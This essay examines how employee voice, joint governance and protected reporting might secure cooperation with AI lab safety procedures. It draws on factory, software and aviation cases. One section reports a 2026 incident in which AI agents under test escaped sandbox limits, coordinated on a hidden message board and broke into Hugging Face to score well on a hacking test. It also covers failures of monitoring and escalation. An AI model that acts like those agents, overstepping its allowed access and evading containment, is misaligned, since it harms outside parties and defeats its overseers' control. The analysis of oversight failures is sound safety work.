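# Employee voice, joint governance and profit-sharing as ways to secure cooperation with safety procedures at AI labs

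## Safety procedures at AI labs and what cooperating with them involves

Employee voice, joint governance and profit-sharing give workers, respectively, a say in how their company runs, a share in its decisions and a share in its earnings. Mines, railways, airlines and factories have used one or another of them for decades, sometimes to improve safety. The companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence write safety procedures too, and they depend on their engineers to follow those procedures, speak up about what goes wrong and object when a procedure is failing.

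Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety procedure at such a lab is any required step meant to prevent harm from a model. OpenAI's procedures are a convenient example because a serious accident in July 2026 led the company to publish a long account of how its testing worked and how it failed.

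### What the procedures ask of an engineer

Before a lab releases a model, it tests what the model can do. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the accident describes one such test, ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security holes in software. Staff switch off the usual safety filters to measure the model's full ability, which makes the test itself hazardous. Engineers cooperate by setting the test up properly, running all of it and passing on the results even when they are very unwelcome. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had not kept within the scope of its tasks, as *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported. OpenAI also has a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, which commits it to halt development of a model that reaches the highest level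 of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework is voluntary, Fortune (2026) noted in July, although the EU's AI Act obliges frontier labs to have a policy of this kind.

For much of its training and testing, a model works inside a sandbox, which OpenAI describes as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that limits what code the model can run and whether its actions reach the outside world. Some tasks need web pages or software packages and others need neither, so staff set the limits case by case. To follow the containment rules, an engineer keeps passwords and network routes away from the model unless the task has approval for them, and does not loosen a setting to get a stalled run moving. OpenAI traces many accidental security gaps to human error, to several seemingly unrelated changes that add up over days or weeks, or to people altering a system without knowing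 what its security depended on.

Automated monitors check a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, and alert staff when something looks wrong. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026, the monitors should notify safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the run. A chain of thought does not always reflect what drives a model's behavior, as Fortune (2026) noted in its article on the new rules, so there may be a problem even when the monitors raise no alert.

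Escalation means handing a problem to someone with the authority to deal with it. OpenAI had an incident plan before the accident and is now adding to it a severity scale, a list of the teams that must take part and a statement of who may halt a run.

### Compliance, reporting and challenge

Cooperating with these procedures involves compliance, reporting and challenge. Compliance means carrying out the required steps properly. For example, an engineer whose model is due out on Friday runs every test on the final version instead of reusing last week's results from a nearly identical one. Reporting means telling others about errors and warning signs. If the engineer sees in a log that the model opened a web page it should not have been able to reach, she writes it up, even though the run finished normally, nobody else has noticed and the setting that allowed it was her own mistake. Challenge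 means objecting when a procedure is missing, weak or ignored. She might tell her manager that the tests are too easy to show anything about the new model, and ask to delay the release.

Orders and surveillance can secure a fair amount of compliance. A manager can specify a step, set a deadline and check the records to see whether someone completed it. A completed checklist also provides some evidence, though weak, that the work was careful.

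Reporting is harder to command because it depends on knowledge that the employee has and the manager lacks. Nobody can discipline a person for keeping quiet about a log entry that no one else read. Closer surveillance may even reduce reporting if staff expect managers to use the records to find culprits. Three safety staff whom OpenAI fired in 2026 wrote that their dismissal had left colleagues afraid to speak up (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A lab can still order people to report events that it has defined beforehand, and monitors catch some events without human help. That leaves unusual events that fit no definition, and with a new technology those may be the important ones.

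An order to challenge a plan would usually have to come from the person whose plan it is. Some managers invite objections, but they cannot specify them in advance. An employee who expects to lose the argument and some goodwill has good reason not to pursue an objection.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model set up to act by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to do this. They were trying to score well on a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the episode, and they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish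 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Several people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in.

Some OpenAI employees had been uneasy for months. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes emails in which two employees told executives that the newest models lacked appropriate monitoring during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the release on time, and no new precautions followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The employees are anonymous and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters saw the messages. The two employees could raise concerns, but they had no authority to make the people who set the schedule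 act on them.

Around May 26 an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, along with cases of agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI mentions no response to this discovery. About six weeks later the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know that the board existed, so any report the team made had not reached them. Reporting failed, either because the team told nobody or because it told someone who did not act on it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anybody hid anything, and it seems likelier that people did not understand what the team had found. Agents leaving notes for one another may well have looked like a curiosity rather than something to report, and OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Still, the employees who spoke to the Times said that the company had repeatedly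 dismissed questions or acted on them too slowly, and a team with that experience might not bother to report another oddity.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board and working their way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run need not stop. As far as the record goes, they had complied with the procedure, and their diagnosis was correct. But no one challenged the advice by objecting that a test should not continue while its agents were out of bounds. A lack of understanding again looks like the main cause, since agents in a hacking test were hacking, which is easy to mistake for the test working as planned. Unclear authority may also have played a part. OpenAI later promised to clarify who decides on pausing a run, which suggests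 that the answer was unclear in June. A responder who is unsure whether she can stop a colleague's experiment has a reason to conclude that stopping it is unnecessary.

A week later, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the internal software service that hosted the message board. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They quickly and competently took it offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its maker, and testing resumed on July 7. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that there was a message board, or what the communication between agents meant, although responders had identified the board on June 27. This was the second time that reporting to leaders had broken down. The leaders also failed to understand the incident, treating it as a security fault, and nobody in charge seems to have asked why the models were behaving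 this way. Agents were back on the internet on July 8, a day after testing resumed.

Staff could report or object to little during the break-in because they did not know about it. The monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, as Forlini notes. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. OpenAI's staff did not find evidence that their own agents were responsible until July 20. The agents raised no alarm either, though METR found between three and six whose reasoning briefly touched on alerting a human, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

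The warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the sightings of May and June one after the other, but the people on call saw them one at a time, presumably among false alarms. OpenAI also wrote its own account while state attorneys general were already asking questions, and it left the review of how its staff responded to separate work. The causes are therefore partly guesswork, and unwillingness to cooperate is the hardest to detect, because an employee's decision not to file a report leaves no trace in such an account. The clearest sign of reluctance comes from a different episode and concerns the company more than its staff. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks about OpenAI agents hijacking a German wiki site, and OpenAI confirmed the event only after Reuters published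 the story (Nolan, 2026).

The choice of remedy depends on whether understanding and authority were the main gaps. A share of the profits cannot make an on-call engineer understand what a message board means. A better channel might have brought the May sighting to the people who answered the June alarm, and a clear right to halt the run might have changed their advice. OpenAI emphasizes detection and says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but the alarm did work on June 27, and people decided to continue anyway.

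A similar incident happened after the reforms. On September 20, a month after OpenAI announced the 30-minute rule, another agent got past its internet restrictions. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected and that there was confusion about whether it should have. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time since the July attack (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Eight days after the incident, the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision DT Next attributes to security concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. Researchers' objections can therefore succeed, at least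 in a company under that much public scrutiny.

### Injuries and disasters

The July break-in injured nobody at OpenAI, and much of the damage fell on another company. An older industry would class it as a failure of process safety, which means preventing rare, large accidents in hazardous systems. Such accidents may harm outsiders as well as workers. Occupational safety means protecting workers from injuries on the job, such as falls, burns and crushed hands. A big plant has enough minor injuries to count every month but may go decades without a disaster, so its injury figures can look excellent even when a disaster is close.

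BP's refinery at Texas City is the standard example. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while faulty instruments gave misleading readings of the level. The liquid escaped, its vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The year before, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, concluded in its 2007 report that BP had treated this low rate as a sign of safety, although it did not reflect the danger from the process itself. The Board also found that staff had ticked off steps they had not carried out, and that some feared retaliation if they reported problems. Two months before the explosion, consultants BP had hired reported that workers at the site were unusually afraid of a catastrophic accident.

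Many studies of worker participation count injuries. If injuries become rarer after a mine sets up a safety committee, the miners are better off, but Texas City is a reason for caution about treating that drop as evidence about disasters. Workers' motives also differ between mines and AI labs. A miner who reports a loose roof is protecting himself, while an AI engineer who holds up a release is mostly protecting strangers, sometimes to her own team's disadvantage.

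Three kinds of arrangement might make such an engineer more likely to act. Employee voice is any attempt by staff, alone or together, to change how their workplace runs without leaving it, such as the ignored emails at OpenAI. Joint governance goes further and gives employees or their representatives a right to share in decisions, for instance on a safety committee or company board, so that managers cannot settle every question alone. Financial participation ties pay to the company's results through profit-sharing, shares or options. The hope is that people take better care of what they partly own, but at a lab hurrying to release its next model, the same shares may reward employees for rushing.

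## Employee voice, and why people may follow rules they helped to make

### What counts as voice

The idea of voice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when an organization they belong to declines. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and speak up to put things right (voice). The threat of exit can make voice more effective, since a manager has more reason to listen to an engineer who could easily find another job. Belfield (2020) argues in *Activism by the AI Community* that this explains much of what AI researchers had won from their employers by 2020, because they were scarce and companies were afraid of losing them.

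Richard Freeman and James Medoff applied the idea to trade unions in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984). They argued that a union has a "monopoly face" when it uses its control of labour to push up wages, and a "collective voice" face when it brings workers' complaints to management and gets them dealt with. They also explained that voice often needs a group, because an employee who complains alone takes the whole risk of annoying her boss, while everyone in the workplace benefits if the problem is fixed.

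Whistleblowing is closely related to employee voice. A whistleblower takes evidence of wrongdoing outside management, typically to a regulator or a journalist, and often because voice has failed. Consultation is a weak form of voice, in which managers ask for opinions but remain free to ignore them. *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* (Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen, 2017) describes a scale that runs from merely taking part, through having some influence and deciding jointly, to full control. A safety team that asks engineers to comment on a finished test and adopts it unchanged the next day has consulted them only minimally.

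### Four routes from a say to cooperation

Having a say in a rule might make someone follow it more carefully for several reasons, and these reasons lead to different predictions.

The simplest explanation for why people may follow rules they helped to make is that their suggestions improve the rules. The people who run a test know which step crashes, which instruction nobody can follow and which check always gives the same result. If they report these problems, and the test's designers listen and can tell a real fault from a nuisance, the new version will be easier to carry out properly and will catch more. This benefit doesn't depend on how staff feel about being consulted, so an engineer who joined yesterday gains as much as the one who suggested the change.

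Helping to write a rule, by contrast, affects only the people who took part. Someone who has argued for a rule in front of her colleagues and agreed to it will feel awkward about skipping it the following week. This assumes that people like to act consistently with their own decisions and that a group notices when a member does not. If that is right, the effect should fade as staff turn over, which is a drawback at a company where many engineers joined after the rules were written.

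Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. The argument is that people accept rules from an authority they regard as legitimate, and that they judge its legitimacy partly by whether someone with an open mind heard them out and gave reasons. An engineer who argued against a test and lost may still run it conscientiously. This works only if the hearing is real, or at least looks real, and if people care about legitimacy when nobody is watching.

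Reciprocity is the idea that people who feel well treated give something back, while people who feel badly treated take less care. It matters most for care that managers cannot easily observe. A say in the rules is only one form of good treatment, and a pay rise might work as well. A grateful engineer also might not respond by working more safely. She may instead hurry to get a release out on time, if that is what her manager mainly wants.

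*AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the information staff supply and whether they feel heard. It proposes a randomized trial on about 2,000 management consultants, some of whom would talk every week to an AI agent instead of a human coach. The agent might collect suggestions better than a person does and still leave the consultants feeling less heard. The trial has no results yet. The paper also notes that most of the evidence linking voice to productivity comes from manufacturing, including a study of 30,000 American manufacturers. Productivity is also different from following rules, a limitation that applies to the most famous experiment in this field too.

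### The pajama factory

In 1947 Lester Coch, the personnel manager at the Harwood pajama factory in Marion, Virginia, and the psychologist John French tested different ways of changing workers' jobs there. French had studied under Kurt Lewin, who held an early form of the authorship argument. Lewin believed that making a decision in a group has a "freezing" effect that leads people to stick to it, partly out of commitment to the others. This mattered to Harwood because output fell and people quit whenever the company moved workers to new tasks.

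*Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) reconstructs an experiment in which Coch and French set out to change the jobs and piece rates (the pay for each unit of work) of 46 workers in four groups. Eighteen pressers were the control group. Managers called them into the office, told them that competition made the change necessary and let them ask questions. Thirteen folders got a fuller explanation and chose representatives to help design the new job and set the rate. In the other two groups, of eight and seven workers, everyone took part directly.

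The pressers filed grievances over the new rate, and three of the 18 left within 40 days. Their output fell to about two-thirds of its old level and stayed there for a month, according to Learn2Reinvent's *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change* (2019). French reported that with full participation, output climbed to about 15 percent above its level before the change. About two and a half months after the company broke up the control group, Coch and French brought 13 of the pressers back together for another new job. This time they let all of them take part, and the group quickly reached the desired speed.

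That second round is the best part of the experiment because it compares the pressers with themselves, although by then they had had a good deal of practice at changing jobs, and the five missing pressers may have been the most discontented. The comparison between the groups is much weaker because the groups were tiny and did different work. Lewin had also already described the pressers as a close-knit group that held output to 50 units a day and turned on a member who made too many, whose output reached 92 after the company split up the group.

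The pressers set the limit of 50 themselves and kept to it, even though management opposed it and it reduced their pay somewhat. If helping to make a rule commits people to it, it commits them just as firmly to a bad rule. A team of engineers could, for example, agree among themselves that nobody needs to run the slow half of a test.

It is also unclear how much say the participating groups had. They helped to choose methods and rates, but management had already decided that costs must come down, and Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen conclude that Harwood used participation mainly as a management tool. To show why cuts were necessary, Coch and French held up two garments and told the workers that one, made in 1946, had sold for twice the price of the other, made in 1947. Desmond and Wilson object that consumer prices generally rose by 17 percent between June 1946 and March 1947. A union official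 would have asked about the pajama prices, although the general rise does not prove that they were false.

The workers had just joined a union, whose job included negotiating piece rates. William Gomberg, a senior union official, later said that nobody had told the union about the experiment. He described mounting tension, a walkout and a new shop steward who denounced both the union's officers and the management. Alfred Marrow, who ran the company, replied that the walkout was a quarrel inside the union. The dispute can't be settled now, but if Gomberg was right, the classic evidence that participation wins cooperation comes from a factory where some workers felt tricked by the experiment and went on strike. People who suspect that a consultation is a sham may well be less cooperative than if no one had asked them.

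French later repeated the experiment with Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås in a Norwegian shoe factory, with the union's knowledge, and published the results in 1960. Output did not rise above that of the comparison groups. Attitudes to management improved somewhat, mainly among workers who thought they ought to have such a say. The Norwegian groups could influence matters such as who did which job, but not how much to produce, so the experiment may have tested a weaker form of participation. Still, the original result should not carry too much weight, because the effect was smaller in another company's factory with a union present.

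### Fair procedures and obedient answers

In *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005), Tom Tyler and Steven Blader surveyed corporate bankers and a much larger sample of American employees in many kinds of work. They asked how closely people followed their employer's rules and what they thought of them. Expecting punishment or reward explained some of the differences in how closely people followed the rules, but believing that the rules were legitimate and matched their own values explained more. Employees who thought their workplace's procedures were fair were more likely to see the rules that way.

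This evidence is the closest to the subject because it concerns following rules, but it relies largely on self-reports. Contented employees may answer every question favourably, including those about fairness and obeying rules, and so produce a link between the two that does not exist in their behaviour. Staff at Texas City ticked off steps they had not carried out, and they could have misreported their compliance in a survey just as easily.

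Even if the link between fairness and compliance is real, fairness might also make people slower to object when a rule is failing, because they trust the people who wrote it. The survey was not designed to test this.

### Software developers under formal rules

Research is mixed on whether engineers and other employees dislike procedures, despite engineers' reputation for hating them. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) reviews some studies that linked written rules with stress, absence and a sense of powerlessness, and others that linked them with satisfaction and commitment. For example, Dennis Organ and Charles Greene found in 1981 that rules created some conflict between technical professionals' duties but clarified their jobs enough that, on balance, they felt less alienated. In manufacturing and profit-making companies, most studies also found more innovation where there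 were more formal procedures.

Adler and Borys thought researchers should have asked what kind of rules a workplace had, instead of measuring how many. They distinguished coercive procedures, which are used to extract effort and obedience, from enabling ones, which help people master their work. People using an enabling procedure know the reason for each step and how it fits into the whole, have some latitude in applying the procedure, and can fix it when it breaks down. The same paperwork can be coercive or enabling. If a developer has to record every change to a program, colleagues may use the record to find a fault, or a manager may use it to find someone to blame.

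One starting point is the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's observation in the 1950s that workers readily accept rules that serve them as well as their managers. Safety rules are the usual example, although a release test at an AI lab mainly protects people outside the lab.

Paul Adler had seen an enabling system at NUMMI, a car plant in Fremont, California, that General Motors closed in 1982 and reopened with Toyota two years later. Jobs there were as regimented as any in the industry, with even hand movements specified. But as Adler described in *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993), the assembly workers worked in teams to time one another with stopwatches, compare methods and write the standard they all then followed. Most of these workers had come from the old plant, where about a fifth of the staff might be absent on a given day. At NUMMI absence fell to three or four percent. The workers' role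 in setting standards cannot explain the whole drop, since the new management also brought in Toyota's production system and promised to avoid layoffs.

Adler's later research on software developers is more useful here, because AI engineers, unlike assembly workers, do not repeat the same task every minute or so. In the early decades, programmers worked much like craftsmen, each handling a problem from start to finish, and this did not suit very large programs. In the 1980s the US Air Force examined 17 major software contracts and found all of them over budget and late, by 75 percent on average. The Department of Defense funded an institute at Carnegie Mellon University to develop a more dependable way to write software.

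The institute produced the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale for rating organizations. At level 1, success depends on talented people and heroics. By level 3, every project must use an approved version of a documented standard process, which includes training and peer review. At level 5, staff measure their work, look for the causes of defects and keep revising the process. Assessors put 80 percent of the 132 organizations they rated between 1987 and 1991 at level 1. Among the 1,543 they rated from 2000 to mid-2004, the share was below 10 percent.

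In *Beyond Hacker Idiocy*, Adler studied four units of a large consulting firm, which he calls GCC, that had adopted the model and reached fairly high levels. One developer had come from a company where they decided everything with just their manager. At GCC, the developer received a set of Instructions that covered how to lay out code and even where on a form to write the number of a change request. The developer was shocked, having expected to bring their own knowledge of how to do the job.

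Some time later she had grudgingly come round. She still called herself "pretty allergic to all this paperwork", and it took up a lot of her time. But 30 or 40 other people might need to work on the same code, and they could do so only if everyone identified changes in the same way. She added that the Instructions had been revised so much by the time they reached her that they were mostly right.

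She did not say that she had written the rules. Her reasons were that they worked and that her colleagues depended on them, and both could be true of rules she had no part in writing. Her account instead supports the better-procedures argument, because she inherited rules that other people had already complained about and corrected. It also suggests that people may keep a rule because they can see who would suffer if they broke it, a reason the four mechanisms leave out. Adler stresses this, arguing that the formal process made developers depend on one another more and that they gradually stopped thinking of themselves as lone hackers. Staff at an AI lab can see the colleague who needs a readable change log, but not the stranger whom a containment rule protects.

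A 2005 article by Adler, McGarry and Irion-Talbot offers better support for participation. It covers two units of Computer Sciences Corporation, a large American contractor, that had reached level 5. Developers and managers in these units said that the higher levels brought a considerable burden of paperwork, but that they usually found the discipline helpful rather than coercive. According to the article, four things made this possible: broad staff participation in defining and refining the process, a strong business reason for seeking certification, managers who kept committing time and money to the work, and efforts to persuade developers to adopt a disciplined way of working. Because the units had all four, we can't tell how they would have fared with the other three and a process written by head office.

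A weakness of both studies is that they looked at places where formal rules had taken hold. Developers who could not bear the Instructions had presumably left GCC or never applied, and an organization that tried for level 5 and gave up would not have appeared in either study. According to a critique on the website Satisfice, the model was unpopular with many of the most competitive and innovative companies selling packaged software. Those companies were probably more like today's AI labs than a government contractor was. They were racing to release new products, whereas a contractor had a customer who cared about the process and could insist on it.

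The interviews also don't show what developers did on the evening before a deadline. Adler found that the pressure to make a profit sometimes encouraged the new discipline and sometimes held it back or distorted it. In a later article, *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy*, he was less hopeful that procedures could be cleanly divided into good and bad, and argued that even an enabling bureaucracy usually feels both enabling and coercive to the people in it. The developer at GCC seems to have had this mixed reaction, since she complained about the rules but, as far as one can tell, followed them.

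### Defective tires

The evidence on reciprocity comes mostly from cases in which employers treated people badly. In August 2000 Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires, many of them on Ford Explorers, because the tread could separate from the steel belts and burst the tire at speed. American safety officials linked the tires under investigation to 271 deaths. A disproportionate number of these tires came from one factory in Decatur, Illinois, that had been through a long and bitter labour dispute.

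Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, examined whether a labor dispute at Firestone contributed to tread separations in its tires. Early in 1994 the company demanded 12-hour shifts alternating between days and nights, and a 30 percent pay cut for new hires. The contract ran out in April and the union struck in July. Firestone hired replacements, and when the strikers gave up the following May, it took them back only gradually, without a contract, to work beside their replacements. The two sides did not settle until December 1996.

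Krueger and Mas compared tires that Decatur made in 1994–96 with its tires from other years and with those from two other plants, one in Canada and a nonunion one in North Carolina. After adjusting for the tires' age and the numbers produced, they found that the dispute-era Decatur tires led to more than four times as many injury or damage claims as expected. These tires accounted for 9 percent of production in the main size and about half of the failures. Complaints to the government showed much the same pattern, as did Firestone's own laboratory tests, in which engineers ran tires faster and faster until they burst. The laboratory tests rule out some other explanations, such as the design of the Explorer or hot weather in the states where the tires were used.

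Tires drew more complaints if they were made in the first half of 1994, when experienced workers were still in the plant and the company was demanding concessions, or from late 1995, when returning strikers and replacements were working side by side. Tires made early in the strike, when replacements with little training were doing much of the work, drew relatively few, so inexperience does not seem to explain the pattern. Tires were built largely by hand, and workers had a lot of discretion over how carefully they wrapped the belts. The timing therefore fits the idea that people who feel cheated take less care.

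The evidence also fits other explanations. Returning strikers and replacements may have been too hostile to help one another or pass on a warning, and inspectors may have grown lax. Retired workers testified that managers preached quality but punished anyone who missed the production target. Fatigue may also have played a part, but defects surged in early 1994, before shifts were lengthened, and declined after the settlement even though the factory kept 12-hour shifts (without the switching between day and night). Quality Magazine's *Firestone Revisited* reported that Firestone admitted to manufacturing problems at Decatur but denied that labour strife was a factor. Krueger and Mas call their evidence circumstantial and warn that people investigated this factory only because its tires had failed.

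They estimate that the extra defects killed more than 40 people, none of whom had any part in the dispute. Decatur is a closer parallel to an AI lab than most factories are, because the workers' carelessness, if that is what it was, harmed strangers. But the case is not evidence that treating people unusually well makes them unusually careful. A company might also avoid a bitter fight without giving staff a say.

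A randomized experiment gives better evidence on the effect of adding a channel for voice. *Improving Management Through Worker Evaluations*, published by Jing Cai and Shing-Yi Wang in 2022, reports an experiment at a Chinese car manufacturer in which workers in randomly chosen teams evaluated their managers every month. Fewer of these workers quit than in the other teams, their output rose, and they reported being happier. Cai and Wang attribute this mainly to managers treating workers better once they were being evaluated. Because the teams were chosen at random, there is less reason to worry than at Harwood that the groups differed to begin with. But the study measured quitting and output, not skipped steps or unreported faults, and a team can raise its output by skipping steps.

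### A release test, before and after

An invented example shows how the mechanisms would work together at a lab. A safety team, working alone, writes a test that engineers must run before every release. The engineers give the final version of the model 400 hacking tasks with the safety filters off, and the lab holds the model back if it completes 8 percent or more. Two people must then read the log of every task in which the model tried to reach the internet.

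The engineers soon notice that 60 of the tasks no longer run because the software they depend on has changed. The instructions count any task the model does not complete as a failure. The model completes 30 of the 400 tasks, or 7.5 percent, so it passes. The test also takes four days, but the final version is usually ready only two days before launch, so the engineers test last week's version and record the result under the final version's name. As things stand, everyone involved is right to think the test is a formality.

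Now the safety team and the engineers rewrite the test together. Broken tasks no longer count, so the same 30 successes are now 8.8 percent of 340, and the lab holds the model back. The launch date moves to at least four days after the final version is ready. These fixes came from knowledge that only the engineers had, and the fixes will help people who were not at the meeting. The engineers who took part may also run the test more carefully because it is partly theirs, although the Norwegian shoe factory case is a reason not to count on that.

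Then the engineers ask to drop the second reader, who rarely finds anything. They may be right, but they also have to do the reading, and staff with a say in a rule can use it to reduce their own work. The safety team would do better to test the claim than to refuse outright or give way to keep the peace. It plants 20 known violations in the logs and finds that a single reader misses three. The team keeps the second reader and shows everyone the figures. The engineers who wanted their evenings back didn't get the change, but they got a hearing and a reason, which is what procedural fairness requires.

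To keep the test from being gradually loosened, the safety team might retain the final say on any change that makes it easier to pass. This resembles the arrangement at Harwood, where workers chose the methods and management chose the goals, but it is easier to justify here because the people the test protects are not present to speak for themselves. The engineers should know about this limit before they start, or they will feel as deceived as some of the pajama workers apparently did. The safety team also can't grant the four days itself, because that decision depends on the executives who set the launch date, none of whom came to the meeting.

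## Reporting mistakes without punishment

The people running even a good release test will make mistakes, and often nobody else will notice. Suppose an engineer opens a network route to get a stalled run moving, forgets to close it and discovers on Monday that the model could access the internet all weekend. If she tells the safety team, they can check what the model did and change the tool so that such routes close automatically, but she could avoid an awkward conversation and perhaps a bad review by closing the route and saying nothing.

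Protected reporting shields people from punishment when they report honest errors, whether their own or someone else's. Forgetting the route was an honest error. The engineer would have been reckless if she had known the danger and left it open anyway to avoid restarting the run. If she had then deleted the log entry, she would have been deceiving her colleagues. Under protected reporting, she could be punished for the deletion but not for forgetting. Most arguments are about recklessness, because it depends on what she was thinking at the time. The psychologist James Reason popularized the test of asking whether another competent person in the same position might well have done the same thing. If so, punishing her mostly teaches her colleagues to keep quiet about mistakes.

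Whistleblowers, by contrast, usually expose someone else's wrongdoing. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing them for reporting it, but do not excuse their own wrongdoing. Protected reporting also excuses the employee's own error, within limits. The report goes to a small group rather than to the press or the public, although in American aviation that group includes a government inspector.

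### How the airlines do it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) with airlines and unions. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) contains the current rules. An airline, a union and the FAA first sign an agreement covering one group of workers, such as pilots, mechanics, flight attendants or dispatchers.

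Suppose a pilot covered by such an agreement misreads an instruction and descends to the wrong altitude. She sends a report to the airline's ASAP manager, who logs it and passes it to an event review committee, with her name removed if the committee's members prefer. The members are a manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector. They may interview her before deciding whether to accept the report and what to do about it.

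Both decisions require consensus, meaning all three members can live with the result even if none thinks it ideal. The FAA tells airlines and unions not to overrule their own representatives on individual cases, and warns that the program will fail if they do. If the members can't agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the inspector decides whether to accept it. If a report involves no apparent violation, the inspector may skip the meeting and read the minutes.

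The inspector must attend if a report suggests reckless conduct or any of what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. These are the main grounds for refusing a report. In 2018 Congress made acceptance easier by creating a presumption that a voluntary safety report qualifies unless the committee finds otherwise.

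Once the committee accepts the pilot's report, the FAA takes no enforcement action over the violation. She may have to complete retraining or counselling, which the airline should keep out of her personnel file. If she does not complete it, the committee excludes her report and the FAA may investigate. Staying silent is also risky for anyone whose colleagues might report. If the pilot's report implicates her co-pilot and he has not signed it, the committee can invite him to file his own. If he doesn't, his part in the event goes to the FAA.

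The committee has much less power over the airline. If it finds that a confusing checklist caused the error, it can recommend a new one, but the company may decline as long as the program's database records the reason.

ASAP does seem to get people to report. According to FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, it was still a trial for one airline's pilots when Sandia Laboratories studied it in 2000. By 2009, 73 airlines were taking part, under 172 agreements. It is harder to tell whether the program prevents accidents. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) found that the FAA had never compiled the reports nationally and typically received only the number filed each quarter, with little about their content. The auditors also saw the same problems, such as flying at the wrong altitude, come up quarter after quarter with the same proposed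 remedies. The program's confidentiality rules reassure pilots, but they kept the auditors from examining the airlines' own data and make it difficult for any outsider to find out how well the program works.

### Why pilots walked out

The death of a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, on January 16, 2006, led to the audit. He was looking for an oil leak in an airliner's engine while two pilots ran it. Within a day the pilots asked for protection under ASAP, and the committee granted it. An FAA inspector complained that the pilots had been reckless to run the engine at high power at the passenger gate. The committee members disagreed with the inspector, but they had accepted the pilots' report before the FAA knew the cause of the accident. The rules at the time excluded "intentional disregard for safety" without defining it. Accident investigators later partly blamed the airline's poor training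 of contract mechanics and the airport's failure to publicize its ban on such engine runs.

The FAA's representative on that committee had once flown for the same airline, and he later gave the company confidential information about the inspector's complaint. This shows that a government representative on a committee may not be neutral.

The auditors worried that some committees treated ASAP as an amnesty that ruled out any corrective action. But many pilots, according to their union, the Air Line Pilots Association, regarded even extra simulator sessions and check rides (flights on which an instructor examines a pilot) as punishment. Pilots and airlines also disagreed about what happens when the company learns of an event in some other way. A pilot who has reported a mistake may believe it is forgiven, while her manager may believe he has only promised not to use the report and can still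 discipline her on other evidence.

Pilots at Delta ended their program in December 2006 over disputes of this kind, and pilots at American, Comair and US Airways had done the same by May 2009. In these cases, the two sides had signed an agreement and then discovered that they understood it differently, usually when a pilot's career was at stake. Delta's pilots came back in January 2009, after more than two years and only at the FAA's urging. US Airways also restarted its program, and American was restarting its own. These restarts suggest that trust can be repaired, but slowly. The FAA's *ASAP Reporting Guide* advises airlines not to start a program until everyone has committed to its terms.

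The audit does not estimate how many reports the airlines lost or whether flying became more dangerous. But the airlines knew they had a problem, because the pilots' unions withdrew openly. Engineers with no union and no agreement to cancel would probably stop reporting, and their managers might take the silence to mean that all was well.

### Close calls on the railways

American railways adapted the idea in 2007, when the Federal Railroad Administration began to test its Confidential Close Call Reporting System. A close call is an event that could have caused an accident but did not, such as a train passing a stop signal on an empty track. Railways had traditionally punished such errors severely. A locomotive engineer who ran a stop signal could lose his certificate and be out of work for a time.

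The railway system puts an extra step between the worker and his employer. He reports to an outside body, originally the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and later NASA, whose staff remove the details that would identify him. A team of union, management and government representatives then sees the report and looks for causes. The team should not know who he is, so it does not need to promise that it will not hold the error against him.

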